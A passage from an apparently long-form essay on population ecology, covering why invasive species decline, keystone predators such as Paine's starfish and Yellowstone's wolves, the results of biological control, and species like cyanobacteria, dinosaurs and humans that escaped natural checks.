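New enemies are only one possible cause of decline. Strayer and colleagues list six causes that are characteristic of invasions and three that can affect any species. Besides new enemies, the first group includes replacement by a later invader, delayed reactions to crowding, slow damage to the invader's own habitat, genetic problems and deliberate control by people.

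A delayed reaction to crowding can produce a bust without any new check on the population. For example, suppose an island has room for 100 animals, and its food takes a year to respond to grazing. The population doubles each year when the island is nearly empty, and stops growing when there were 100 animals the year before. More exactly, next year's population is this year's times (2 − last year's/100). Starting with 10 animals and then 20, the population goes to 38, 68, 111, 146, 130, 70 and 49. It overshoots because breeding depends on the previous year's conditions, and then it falls by two-thirds. Here it soon starts growing again, but with longer delays or faster breeding it can crash to extinction.

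Invaders can also decline, more slowly, by damaging their own habitat. The Yangtze cordgrass declined partly because it trapped sediment, and some invading earthworms may use up leaf litter that took many years to accumulate. Genetic problems arise when an invasion starts from a few founders, which carry little of their species' variation. Their descendants may thrive until they face a new disease or extreme weather, or until inbreeding weakens them. Strayer and colleagues mention an invasive blackberry in Australia whose decline may have been partly genetic, but they also note that some invaders with almost no genetic variation have been very successful.

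The general causes of decline can affect native species as well as invaders. Plants that thrive on disturbed ground give way as taller vegetation returns. A changing climate can make a place unsuitable for a species. Some ecosystems can also flip between two self-sustaining states, such as a murky lake full of algae and a clear one full of water plants. A species that does well in only one state will crash when the ecosystem flips to the other, though it may return if the ecosystem flips back.

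Native species can boom and bust as well. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* analyzed 102 records of the more abundant waterbirds that recolonised protected wetlands in Spain between 1984 and 2023. The population rose and fell at least once in 77% of the records, but only 13 records met a stricter definition, in which a population rose from fewer than 10 to more than 50 on average and then ended at less than half its peak. Still, these birds were returning to their historical range and had not left their old enemies on another continent. A bust in an introduced species is therefore weak evidence on its own that new enemies caused the decline.

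The rusty crayfish is one of the few invasive species whose decline researchers have tried to explain by comparing lakes. Anglers used it as live bait, and it spread through northern Wisconsin from the 1960s, eating fish eggs and uprooting water plants. ECO Magazine's *Invasive Crayfish Sabotages its Own Success, Study Says* describes an analysis of 17 lakes between 1972 and 2017 by the ecologist Eric Larson and his colleagues. Crayfish declined in about half of the lakes, and those lakes all had muddy or sandy bottoms. In the rockier lakes, their numbers stayed high or kept rising.

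Crayfish hide from fish, otters and wading birds among rocks, or among plants if there are no rocks. In some lakes, the share of trapping sites with plants had fallen from 50–60% to about 5% by the time of the analysis. Larson and his colleagues concluded that the crayfish had destroyed their only shelter from predators. On this account, the predators had been there all along but became an effective check only after the crayfish had destroyed most of the plants. In lakes with rocks, the crayfish could destroy the plants and still have somewhere to hide.

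The comparison shows where crayfish declined but doesn't prove why. Parasites, predatory fish and the weather might also have contributed. Larson (2026), in *Is the rusty crayfish (Faxonius rusticus) a transient invader?*, reports that the crayfish have become smaller as well as fewer, but describes the causes as "poorly known", although several research groups have studied the species for decades. Of the papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, only 29% demonstrated a cause for the bust, while 63% offered a hypothesis.

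A bust caused by people is not evidence of self-correction, and people sometimes cause one by accident. They can overharvest introduced signal crayfish for food, for example, without meaning to suppress them. Harvesting usually suppresses a species only while it continues, and sometimes it doesn't work at all. In Yellowstone Lake, 15 years of netting did not make the introduced lake trout population collapse.

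Control also makes natural collapses harder to study. People tend to control the most harmful invaders, so we rarely learn whether those would have declined on their own. The populations left to study are probably milder on average, so a collapse rate based on them, such as the one for exotic birds, may not apply to the most harmful invaders.

### How well do native species resist?

Resident species can resist an invader as soon as it arrives, before it accumulates new enemies. Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik (2004) combined the results of experiments on invading plants and found that native competitors and plant-eaters both greatly reduced the invaders' success. But they found little evidence that residents could keep an invader out altogether. More often, residents limited its abundance once it was established. This resistance may explain why some introduced plants stay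 scarce, but it is less likely to bring down an invader that has already become dominant despite it.

Native predators can also become more effective over time without reducing an invader's numbers, as blue crabs did with zebra mussels in the Hudson River. In the early years of the invasion, 46% of the mussels died each year, so a bed of 1,000 would need 460 new ones a year to stay the same size. Twenty years later, roughly 99% died each year, and the same bed would need 990. A little more than twice as many young would therefore offset a fall in a mussel's chance of surviving the year from 54% to less than 1%.

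Strayer and colleagues report that the mussels' impact on zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water, rose and then fell, with almost no relation to the number of mussels. This was apparently because the mussels' body sizes changed. When hardly any mussels survive a year, few grow large, and small mussels filter less food from the water. The crabs therefore seem to have helped the zooplankton without making the mussels any rarer. This is one of the better outcomes for native life in this literature, and counting mussels alone would not have revealed it.

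### How long does recovery take?

Rusty crayfish provide an unusually good record of what happens to native species after an invader declines. *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines* (Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten Wisconsin lakes sampled in 1987, 2002, 2011 and 2020. In the lakes where the sampling covered both the peak and the decline of the crayfish, water plants returned to the levels found in lakes that had always had few crayfish. Snails increased too but did not reach those levels, probably because they need the plants for food and shelter and so recover later.

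The recovery was better than some researchers had expected, because earlier work had found few plant seeds left in the mud of invaded lakes and suggested that people might have to replant them. Szydlowski and colleagues conclude that lakes may recover without replanting, although nobody can yet reliably predict where crayfish will decline. The recovery was also slow. The invasion began in the 1960s, and crayfish had been declining for up to 33 years in some of these lakes, so native plants and snails spent decades under pressure even in lakes that eventually recovered.

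In the Everglades, an invasive fish declined faster, but its decline helped native fish less. The African jewelfish, an aggressive predator of small animals, reached Everglades National Park in 2000 and stayed scarce for 12 years. Its density then rose 25-fold in a single year, and by 2016 it made up a quarter to a half of the weight of all fish, but by 2018 its population had crashed. *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?* (Flood, Loftus and Trexler, 2024) compared the native fish before, during and after the boom, using records that began in 1978. Two native species had declined by more than 70% during the boom, and four others by 50% to 62%.

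Four years after the crash, the mix of native fish still looked like the mix during the boom and unlike anything in the earlier records. An earlier, more encouraging analysis found that four common native species had returned to the numbers that models predicted from water levels. Both results can be true because the species recovered at different speeds and some had not recovered at all, leaving the community as a whole altered. The records after the crash cover only four years, so they don't show whether the change is permanent.

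Native species sometimes don't recover when an invader declines. Szydlowski and colleagues cite research on cane toads in Australia, which poison their predators. When toad numbers fell, the native community did not recover during the study, perhaps because the toads had done lasting harm to the top predators.

Harm may also grow while people wait for a decline. Soto, Macêdo and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities to biological invasions*, examined 224 long-term records of insects, snails and other small animals in European rivers. In the first five years after a non-native species appeared, the native animals often did as well as before or better. In later years, the effects on both the number of native species and the variety of ways they live were mostly negative. The study compared earlier and later years at the same sites, so warming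 or pollution might explain part of the decline. But if invaders usually did their worst damage early, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Some invaders do little damage until long after they arrive. *The impacts of biological invasions* cites an analysis of 197 introduced plants that took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive. A plant may therefore have been harmless for 50 years because it has not yet started to spread, rather than because its neighbours have brought it under control.

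Waiting for an invasive species to decline on its own risks permanent losses, because its later collapse can't bring back species it has already helped drive extinct. Soto and colleagues summarise the 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. People have established more than 37,000 species outside their native ranges, and there is evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them. This is just under one in ten, though many of the others may be unstudied. Invasions have contributed to at least 60% of documented extinctions, often alongside other causes such as habitat loss.

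## What happens when a natural enemy is removed or brought in?

Ecologists can test whether a check on a population depends on one species by removing that species and seeing whether anything else takes over its role. They can also study what happens when people introduce a missing natural enemy. Both changes are easier to interpret than an unplanned decline because they involve a known species and start at a known time.

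### A shore without starfish

In June 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began prying ochre stars, a large predatory starfish, off a rocky shore at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. He kept an area about eight metres long and two metres high free of them and left the area next to it alone as a control. He suspected that predators keep a community diverse by preventing any one species from monopolising what the others need, which on this shore was space on the rock (*Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, 1966).

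By September, barnacles occupied 60–80% of the available space in the cleared area. By the following June, small mussels and goose barnacles were growing fast and crowding out the first barnacles. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets that grazed there had left. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the control area looked the same as before. Paine expected the mussels to eventually occupy nearly all the rock.

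Some of the species that declined, including a sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it, had never been prey for the starfish. The starfish had protected them by eating the animals that would otherwise have taken their space.

A large increase in another predator did not make up for the loss of the starfish. Whelks, which are predatory snails, became 10 to 20 times as dense where the starfish had been removed. They probably slowed the mussels' spread, but Paine saw no effect on diversity. A whelk eats barnacles one at a time and leaves the empty shells stuck to the rock, whereas a starfish can pull off 20 to 60 at once and leave a bare patch where other species can settle.

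Paine introduced the term "keystone species" in 1969. A keystone species has a large effect on its community relative to its abundance, often because it suppresses a strong competitor.

The original evidence was thin. Paine had one cleared area and one control, and he published before the mussels had finished spreading. He also compared Mukkaw Bay with other shores. A shore in Costa Rica with no such starfish had only 8 species in its food web, against 11 at Mukkaw Bay and 45 in the Gulf of California, where a different starfish was the top predator. But those places differ in many other ways, and he had watched the Costa Rican shore for only five days. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) reports that he was convinced the finding was general more by his later work in New Zealand, where he got a similar result on a similar shore.

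Lafferty and Suchanek also point out that Paine counted only species attached to the rock. A thick mussel bed provides shelter and extra surface for worms, snails, crustaceans and many other animals. If species living on top of other species are included, a shore with starfish on Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, has about 45 species. Where researchers removed the starfish and mussels took over, the total rose to more than 300, so by that count the starfish reduces diversity.

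Both counts are correct, because the mussels were bad for the seaweeds and grazers that needed bare rock and good for the hundreds of small animals that live among mussels. Whether a check on a dominant species benefits its neighbours therefore depends on the neighbour. Only 0.5% of the papers that cite Paine's experiment mention that mussels provide a habitat.

### Otters, urchins and kelp

Fur hunters carried out a much larger removal by accident, eliminating sea otters from most of the North Pacific coast by the early twentieth century. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, the large seaweeds that form underwater forests. In the early 1970s, James Estes and John Palmisano compared Aleutian islands where otters had recovered with islands where they were still absent. The islands with otters had dense kelp and few large urchins. Around the others, urchins had grazed the seabed almost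 bare.

Islands can differ in many ways besides their otters, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than an experiment. But when otters declined again in the western Aleutians in the 1990s, urchins increased and the kelp collapsed, as expected from the comparison. Estes and his colleagues suspected that killer whales had begun to eat the otters. Urchins, the dominant grazer, had at most two natural checks, otters and food, and lack of food limited them only once the kelp forest was gone.

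### The starfish epidemic

In 2013, sea star wasting disease began killing starfish along the Pacific coast of North America. It affected more than 20 species from Mexico to Alaska, including Paine's ochre star, and in effect repeated Paine's experiment along thousands of kilometres of coast. Menge, Cerny-Chipman and colleagues (2016) reported that by September 2014 the density of ochre stars in Oregon had fallen by 59–84%, depending on the site.

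Mussels spread again after the outbreak. Gerraty, Cox-Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad-scale decline*, analyzed more than two decades of records from 17 sites in California and Oregon. The share of the shore covered by mussels rose by about 7.5 percentage points. The lower edge of the mussel beds moved about 13 cm down the shore, while the upper edge barely moved. We would expect this if the loss of starfish was responsible, because starfish set the mussels' lower limit, while heat and drying out set the upper one.

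The average density of the sea palm, a small kelp that grows among mussels on wave-beaten rocks, fell from about 56 plants per square metre to fewer than 4, and recovered only to about 12 from 2017 onward. Repeat photographs of five sites showed mussels occupying much of the rock it had lost. But the starfish died at almost the same time as a record marine heatwave, and sea palms can't survive long in warm water. Gerraty and colleagues conclude that the heat started the decline and that mussels then hindered recovery. In British Columbia, where the water is colder and waves and drifting logs also tear mussels off the rocks, sea palm populations remained stable. So the importance of the starfish depends partly on whether anything else clears space.

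The sunflower star suffered most from the disease, which killed billions of them. Sunflower stars eat urchins. *Star Power*, a study of how well young sunflower stars tolerate warm water, describes research linking the species' disappearance to the loss of kelp forests in northern California, where purple urchins overgrazed the kelp. The heatwave also hurt the kelp, so the loss of this predator was probably not the only cause.

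Researchers took more than a decade to identify what was killing the sea stars. They suspected a virus early on, but later experiments did not support this. In *Vibrio pectenicida strain FHCF-3 is a causative agent*, Prentice, Crandall and colleagues (2025) first exposed 50 healthy sunflower stars to material from sick ones, and 46 became ill and died. No animals died when injected with the same material after it had been heated or passed through a filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, which suggested that the cause was alive and larger than most viruses. Genetic sequencing then found one bacterium, *Vibrio pectenicida*, in every sick animal and at most traces of it in healthy ones.

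To test whether the bacterium causes the disease, the researchers grew it in pure culture and injected it into animals. All 6 animals in the first trial died, and 13 of 14 died in a second trial with lower doses, while every animal injected with heat-killed bacteria survived. The team then recovered the same species of bacterium from the animals that died in the first trial. Blackwood, King and colleagues (2026), in *Microbe Profile*, list how the bacterium spreads and how temperature affects it among the open questions.

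The two starfish have fared differently since. Before the outbreak, the total weight of ochre stars at the sites Gerraty and colleagues followed averaged 60% of each site's record high. The average fell to 26% during the outbreak, then rose to 45% from 2017 to 2024. Ochre stars have recovered substantially without human help, though a few sites remain far behind.

Sunflower stars have not recovered in this way. Prentice and colleagues describe them as functionally extinct in much of their southern range, meaning too few remain to play their former role. Some survive further north, and Gehman, Pontier and colleagues (2025) identify fjords in British Columbia as a refuge. Recovery elsewhere may depend on captive breeding. In late 2025, conservationists placed captive-bred young in the sea off California for the first time, but SIMoN's *First-Ever Temporary Experimental Outplanting of Sunflower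 Stars in California* (2025) reports that they later retrieved the young stars.

In Washington State, a resurgence of the disease delayed a release of sunflower stars planned for October 2025. Michigan Public's *Billions of sea stars have died* (2026) reports that divers released 20 young stars the following spring and found 14 of them in May, with no sign of disease. About 5 billion sunflower stars have died, and nobody expects to breed close to that many.

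### When the predator comes back

A predator that returns may not control its prey as it did before. While starfish are scarce, mussels can grow too large for them to eat, and those mussels remain safe after the starfish return. Gerraty and colleagues warn that ochre stars may therefore recover their former total weight on a shore without controlling the mussels as they once did.

A species that disappears from a site may also be unable to come back. Sea palm spores generally settle within two metres of their parent, so a site that loses its last plants may never get new ones. One population at the southern edge of the sea palm's range died out during the warm water of 1982–83 and has still not returned.

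Predators also protect plants by frightening grazers, and they can frighten far more animals than they could eat. For example, *Sunflower sea star chemical cues locally reduce kelp consumption* found that red sea urchins flee from the scent of sunflower stars and eat less kelp nearby. But the study cautions that grazers on a stripped seabed may be hungry enough to feed despite the scent, in which case fear would have the least effect in the places that most need restoring.

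The longest argument about a predator's return concerns the wolves of Yellowstone National Park. People had eliminated them by the 1920s and greatly reduced the number of cougars. Elk multiplied and ate the willows along streams in the north of the park. Beavers, which need willows for food and dams, disappeared. Without their dams, the streams cut deeper and the water table fell, so in many places the soil became too dry for willows. Officials culled elk and hunters shot them outside the park, but the willows did not recover.

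The US government brought wolves back to Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996. Elk declined and many willows grew taller. Researchers largely agree that the loss of the predators did great damage, but they disagree about how much of it the wolves' return has undone.

Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, argue that the return of wolves caused a strong trophic cascade, a chain of effects that passes from predators through their prey to plants. Between 2001 and 2020, average willow height in a set of monitored plots rose from 92 cm to 192 cm. They converted the heights to crown volumes and found that the average rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, an increase of about 1,500%. They initially reported that this increase was larger than 82% of the effects in a worldwide collection of similar studies, and later corrected the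 figure to about 98%.

A doubling in height can become a sixteenfold increase in volume because, in the study's formula, volume grows with height raised to the power of 3.25. A willow that grows from 92 to 192 cm becomes about 11 times as large. The average volume rose more, by a factor of 16, because the tallest plants add disproportionately to it.

MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, call the formula behind this calculation circular, because the researchers who devised it had calculated each plant's volume partly from its height and then used height to predict volume. This criticism is only partly fair. If all willows were equally wide, volume would rise in proportion to height. It rises much faster in the formula because the researchers measured real willows and found that taller ones are also wider. But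 nobody measured widths in the plots that Ripple and colleagues analyzed, so the 1,500% figure provides no evidence of change beyond the heights themselves. The formula's creators had also warned against using it on heavily browsed plants, which are often lopsided.

The choice of plots is a more serious problem. Researchers measured 22 plots in 2020, but only 3 of them had also been measured in 2001. If willows in the other 19 were already larger in 2001 than the willows measured that year, the comparison exaggerates their growth. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues also object that Ripple and colleagues credited the wolves without accounting for hunters, who killed many elk when the herd left the park. They consider the wolves' effect on willows modest and patchy.

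That view relies heavily on an experiment by Tom Hobbs, David Cooper and their colleagues, who had also collected the height data. For 20 years they fenced elk and bison out of some plots and raised the water table in others with small dams, to separate the effects of browsing and drought. They concluded that a low water table and continued browsing had limited the willows' recovery. Bison, which wolves rarely manage to kill, now do some of the browsing that elk used to do. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*, Hobbs and Cooper think the landscape settled into an alternative state that resisted change when the predators returned.

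Two such states could persist if beavers built dams only where willows were over two metres tall, and willows grew that tall only where a dam kept the ground wet. A valley with beavers and tall willows would then keep them, while a valley that had lost both would not regain them, even if the two valleys had the same number of wolves and elk.

Evidence from one site that Ripple and colleagues describe supports both sides of the argument. In 2020, willows exposed to browsing there averaged 165 cm, compared with 195 cm for willows behind a fence. Browsing no longer limited their growth much, which supports the claim that the wolves' return helped. But even the fenced willows were short for a region where some exceed four metres, so something other than browsing was probably limiting them.

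The two sides disagree less about recovery than about the size of the cascade. Ripple and colleagues accept that the loss of beavers and the erosion of streams have kept the landscape from fully recovering, and say they aimed to measure only the cascade's strength. Similar disagreements continue over other plants. In *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, MacNulty, Brice and colleagues dispute a claim that the density of young aspens increased 152-fold. In an article about research on when restored predators help, UC Santa Cruz (2025) concludes that the best solution is to avoid losing predators in the first place.

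### How often does an imported enemy work?

Biological control is the deliberate use of one species to suppress another. In its classical form, researchers look for an invasive pest's enemies in its original range and release them where the pest has invaded. If invaders thrive because they left their enemies behind, this should work well.

The largest record for insects is BIOCAT, a database of insects that people have released against insect pests. By the end of 2010 it covered more than 6,000 introductions worldwide. In about a third of them, the released insect established a lasting population, and in about a tenth, it brought the pest under satisfactory control. Even the insects that established themselves therefore usually failed to control the pest. The success rate is higher when counted by pest, because people often try several enemies against the same one. Roughly three in ten of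 the targeted pests came under satisfactory control in at least one place.

A separate world catalogue covers about 1,500 releases of natural enemies against weeds up to 2012. In a little over 60% of these releases, the natural enemy became established, and around two-thirds of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control somewhere. "Some degree" is a lower standard than "satisfactory", so these figures don't prove that weeds are twice as easy to control as insects.

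Enemies that arrive by chance probably do worse than those released deliberately, because biological control workers choose species known to attack the pest, rear them in large numbers and release them at a suitable time and place. The low success rate of these releases is a reason to doubt that a newly arrived enemy will usually control an invader.

When control does work, it can greatly reduce a pest within a decade. Settlers brought prickly pear cacti to Australia from the Americas, and by the 1920s the plants had overrun about 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, much of it so densely that farmers abandoned the land. Decades of cutting, burning and poisoning had not stopped them, and neither had native insects. In 1925, researchers imported eggs of *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a moth from Argentina whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads and let in rot. Within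 about eight years of the first releases, the moth had destroyed most of the dense stands. Both species still live in Australia at much lower densities, and when the cactus recovers in one place, the moth tends to find it again.

The same moth is a threat elsewhere. People introduced it to the Caribbean in 1957 to control prickly pears, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native relatives of the Queensland cactus, including rare species.

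### When both sides evolve

A virus used to control Australia's rabbits worked at first but later became less effective. European rabbits had spread across much of the continent, eating pasture and native plants, when scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950. The virus comes from South American rabbits, in which it causes only a mild disease. In European rabbits, the original strain killed more than 99% of those it infected, and the population crashed.

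Within a few years, less deadly strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and mostly bite live ones. If mosquitoes pick up the virus at the same daily rate from any infected rabbit, a strain that kills in 20 days will be picked up twice as often as one that kills in 10. The most common strains still typically killed 70–95% of infected rabbits, because milder ones produced too little virus in the skin to spread well.

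The rabbits also evolved, as the survivors of each epidemic tended to be more resistant and passed on their resistance. At one site, researchers infected young rabbits with a standard strain over several years. It killed about 90% of them at first, but only about 25% after the population had been through seven epidemics. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, and Australia turned to another virus, which escaped from an island test site in 1995 and made the population crash again.

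Myxomatosis continued to hold rabbits below their earlier numbers, but its strength in the first year was a poor guide to its strength a decade later. Evolution can also strengthen a check, as when native predators or parasites become better at attacking an invader. Whether a check weakens or strengthens depends on what helps each side reproduce, and keeping rabbits scarce does not help a virus reproduce.

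### Enemies that became invaders

In 1935, Australian sugar researchers released about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to control beetles whose larvae eat the roots of sugar cane. The larvae live underground and the adult beetles feed high on the plants, so the toads rarely encountered either. There is no good evidence that they reduced the damage to the crop. They ate other small animals instead and spread across northern Australia, where they poison the quolls, large lizards and snakes that try to eat them.

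The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the southeastern United States, did more lasting harm. Officials released it in Hawaii in 1955, and on the Polynesian island of Moorea in 1977, to control the giant African snail, an invasive crop pest. Within about ten years, it had eaten almost all of Moorea's wild native tree snails, including species found nowhere else. Some of those species survived only because zoologists had collected them in time. The giant African snail declined in many places, but its populations also tend to collapse after rapid growth in places without wolfsnails, so the wolfsnail may have contributed little to the decline.

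The moth succeeded partly because it depends on one group of plants. When prickly pears became scarce, the moth did too. A predator with a broad diet doesn't have this limit. If a wolfsnail can live on any of ten kinds of snail, and one of them is common and breeds fast, that species will keep wolfsnails numerous while they eat the last members of the other nine. Biological control programmes therefore now test, before releasing a candidate, whether it will attack native species.

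A predator with a broad diet isn't always harmful, though. The ochre star that Paine studied eats many kinds of animal, and it ate enough mussels and barnacles to stop them from covering the rock.

### One invader replaces another

One invader can also check another, as when quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels in the Great Lakes. Zebra mussels spread more readily, so they generally arrived first, but they declined within a few years of the quaggas' arrival.

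The combined population grew because quagga mussels can live on soft mud and in the cold, deep water that covers most of the lake bottom, while zebra mussels mostly need hard surfaces in fairly shallow water. In Lake Michigan, the mussels filtered so much from the water that the spring bloom of microscopic algae, which feeds much of the lake's food web, largely disappeared.

Strayer and colleagues suggest that the replacement of one invader by another could be common. If species that spread quickly tend to be weaker competitors, the first invader will often lose to a slower one that follows. They mention reported cases among plants, insects, crustaceans and rats. A steady flow of new invasions could then cause many earlier invaders to decline without giving native species any relief.

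Introduced species can also help one another establish or do more harm, so that invasions accelerate. Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed the term "invasional meltdown" for this process in 1999. If each arrival left less room for the next, we would expect invasions to slow down instead.

On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, invasive ants and scale insects removed a predator that had been holding back a third invader. Yellow crazy ants lived on the island for decades before forming vast colonies, which they fed partly on the sugary waste of introduced scale insects. The ants protected the scale insects in return, and both multiplied. The ants also killed millions of native red crabs, which had been eating giant African snails and keeping them out of intact forest. The snails were then able to invade where the ants had killed the crabs.

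Critics accept that introduced species sometimes help each other, as the Icelandic lupin helped the plant that replaced it, but they doubt that this often leads to a meltdown. One species helping another doesn't show that invasions are speeding up across a whole community, and invaders also compete with and eat one another. The quagga mussel harmed the zebra mussel, even though the combined damage grew. Simberloff himself acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had conclusively shown a full meltdown.

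An accelerating count of invaders is not enough to demonstrate a meltdown either. If shipping doubles the number of species that reach a lake each decade, and one in ten establishes, the number of new invaders will double each decade even if none of them helps another. To detect a meltdown, researchers would need to find that a growing share of arriving species establish, and that the invaders already present are causing the increase.

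## Has any species escaped every check?

Mussels, toads and crayfish have dominated particular rivers, lakes and regions for decades. The fossil and chemical record covers the whole planet over billions of years, a far longer period in which other species could have brought a dominant one down. In at least three cases they never did: oxygen-producing bacteria permanently changed the atmosphere, dinosaurs filled nearly all the roles of large land animals until an asteroid struck, and humans now far outweigh all wild mammals. Of the three, only humans are a single species, since the bacteria and the dinosaurs were large groups whose members kept replacing one another.

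### Bacteria that changed the air

About 3 billion years ago, cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen. For hundreds of millions of years, very little of that oxygen stayed in the air. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Horne and colleagues in which a shortage of phosphorus held the bacteria back. Phosphorus enters the sea from weathered rock, and dead microbes carried it down into the sediment. While the air had no oxygen, the organic matter in those sediments could not weather and release its phosphorus again. As the bacteria grew, they therefore buried more of the phosphorus they needed. In some runs of the model, this check lasts indefinitely.

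On Earth, this check failed between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when the atmosphere became permanently rich in oxygen. Oxygen could then weather the old sediments and free their phosphorus, which removed the check. A new feedback probably held oxygen at around a tenth of its present level for more than a billion years, but it did not restore the old atmosphere. Algae and plants later took over much of the photosynthesis, using machinery inherited from captured cyanobacteria. Cyanobacteria then had competitors, but the atmosphere remained rich in oxygen.

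Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, but nobody knows how many kinds died out. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction one of the most disastrous in the planet's history. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, write that evidence of one "remains scant", though they think it reasonable to infer that it happened. Few microbes leave identifiable fossils. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* provides indirect evidence. It found far more diversity in a modern oxygen-free community than in the oxygen-exposed water nearby, and suggests that oxygen curtailed many ancient lineages. But it compared living microbes at a single site, so it can't show the scale of the loss. Some of the microbes that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived by retreating from it, and such microbes still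 live in mud, deep underground and in the guts of animals.

### Why mammals stayed small

Mammals and dinosaurs both appeared more than 200 million years ago. For about the next 140 million years, no known mammal grew much larger than a badger. The usual explanation is incumbency, the advantage of already occupying a role. In the model of two competitors, a species can sometimes keep out a rival because it arrived first. Dinosaurs may have done this on a much larger scale. To become one-tonne grazers, the descendants of a small insect-eater would have had to pass through every size in between, competing at each size with dinosaurs already well adapted to it. This could have kept mammals small even if they might eventually have become equally good grazers.

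The best evidence that dinosaurs kept mammals small is what happened after the dinosaurs were gone. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) includes a reconstruction in which the size of the largest mammals rises steadily after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. That timing is hard to explain if mammals had merely been slow to evolve the right bodies. But the extinction removed much else besides the dinosaurs. In 2021 Neil Brocklehurst and colleagues argued that the ancestors of most living mammals had been held back more by other early mammals, many of which also died out, than by dinosaurs. The dominance of dinosaurs therefore explains the small size of early mammals better than it explains their limited variety.

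Algeo and Shen think the asteroid triggered this extinction. Huge volcanic eruptions in India had begun about 250,000 years earlier, and it is unclear how much they contributed. In either case, no competitor, predator or disease wiped out the dinosaurs. The biologist Sean Carroll has argued that an asteroid arriving a few tens of minutes earlier or later would have landed in deep ocean and done much less damage. Large animals tend to fare worst in mass extinctions because they need the most food and the food supply collapses. The dinosaurs' size therefore made them vulnerable, but they had lived with that vulnerability for well over 100 million years before it contributed to their extinction.

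### How much of animal life is human?

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated the carbon in all living things in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018). Humans contained about 60 million tonnes, livestock about 100 million and wild mammals about 7 million. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues made a more detailed census in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), using whole body weight instead of carbon. They estimated that livestock weighed about 630 million tonnes, humans 390 million, wild marine mammals 40 million and wild land mammals about 20 million.

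People did not simply take the place of wild mammals. They also greatly increased the total, as figures compiled in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) show:

| Time | All land mammals (million tonnes) | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | 120 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | nearly 90 |
| 1850 | 250 | 50 |
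| Today | about 1,100 | about 20 |

Marine mammals have declined too. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that the total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, even after a moderate recovery in recent decades. Only about 2% of marine mammal species went extinct in that time, so a count of extinctions would miss most of the decline.

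The figures for wild mammals are uncertain because researchers have global population estimates for only about 6% of land species and have to model the rest. Critics led by Luca Santini used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that about 85% of this came from ten species, and that the method gives unreasonably high populations. The dispute barely affects the comparison with humans, because even if wild land mammals did weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would still make up less than 9% of the total. The ancient figures are weaker, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite them have largely ignored the uncertainty. If wild herds were larger than the table shows, they have declined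 even more, but people have added less to the total.

Weight is also an imperfect measure of dominance. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans make up about one part in 9,000 of all living matter, which is mostly plants, and that Antarctic krill and termites each weigh nearly as much as humanity. Neither has altered the rest of life as much as humans have. Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the total weight of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. Milo (2025) found that human movement is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined.

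### The disappearance of the largest animals

Human dominance began long before farming. Svenning and colleagues list 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more from the late Quaternary, the period that includes the last ice age. Only 11 survive. Australia lost every land species above 50 kg, including giant relatives of the wombat. Large dung beetles and scavenging birds disappeared along with the animals they depended on.

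Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether climate or people caused these extinctions. The timing points to people. Most of Australia's losses fall between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's came only about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600. In each case, people had recently arrived or become more numerous. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, surviving several ice ages at least as severe as the last one. Climate change should also have killed off many plants and small animals, but few died out.

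Genetic evidence supports this. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving large mammal species to reconstruct their past numbers. More than 90% had declined sharply, and the declines matched the spread of humans better than changes in climate. Svenning co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* still describes the relative roles of climate and humans as debated, and cites evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. But the whole pattern would be difficult to explain without humans.

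### How people escaped the usual checks

Predators, food and disease limit the populations of most mammals. People defended themselves against predators with weapons, fire and cooperation, and many of the largest predators, including the sabre-toothed cats, died out. The food supply rose with farming and then with synthetic fertiliser, fossil fuels and more productive crops. Our World in Data describes this as supplying the system with energy that wild animals could never use.

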